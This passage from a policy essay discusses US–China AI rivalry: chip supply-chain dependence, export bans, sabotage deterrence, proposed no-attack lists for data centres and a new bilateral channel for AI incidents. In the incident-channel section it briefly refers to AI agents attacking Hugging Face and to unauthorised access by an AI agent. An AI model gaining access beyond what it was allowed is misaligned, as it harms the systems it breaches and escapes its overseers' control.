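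Entanglement protects the chip factories in Taiwan better than it protects a data centre in Texas, because China's AI programme also depends on those factories. China would lose much less if an American company's training run failed.

China's dependence on the supply chain is also weakening. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia H200 processors they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls may preserve an American lead, but they also reduce what China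 would lose by attacking the supply chain.

A state can also exploit a rival's dependence on its exports. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November. Export bans let each country slow the other without sabotage. For a frightened rival, a ban may be a safer response than an attack, but bans also encourage both countries to find new suppliers and depend less on each other.

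Norms against such attacks exist but are weak. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not use hacking to intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. Volt Typhoon's presence in American utilities suggests that China is at least preparing to break this rule in a war. Iran's and Ukraine's attacks in 2026 made strikes on data centres seem less unusual.

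A narrower agreement might do better. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even during the fighting in May 2025. The United States and China could likewise agree not to attack each other's listed data centres. But such a pact would forbid the sabotage that MAIM depends on, so a rival that feared domination would probably sign only if the agreement also limited AI development at those sites.

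### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, and so far they have agreed mainly on how to communicate about accidents. They held an AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the same two agreements (*Urgent*, 2026).

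The channel could be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* raises the basic questions of what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end.

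A message through the channel would not by itself prove that an incident was accidental, because a state that had deliberately sabotaged a laboratory could also blame a runaway agent and apologise. The victim would want logs showing what the agent had done, but the other government might refuse to share them because they would reveal how its best systems worked. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

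Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A week later, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors agree on which models are dangerous.

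Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

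None of this yet limits the AI systems that rivals fear most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But a builder planning to harden a major site could still use the dialogue to tell the other government what the site is for and offer to discuss inspections, before that government sees satellite pictures of the excavation and suspects a more alarming purpose.
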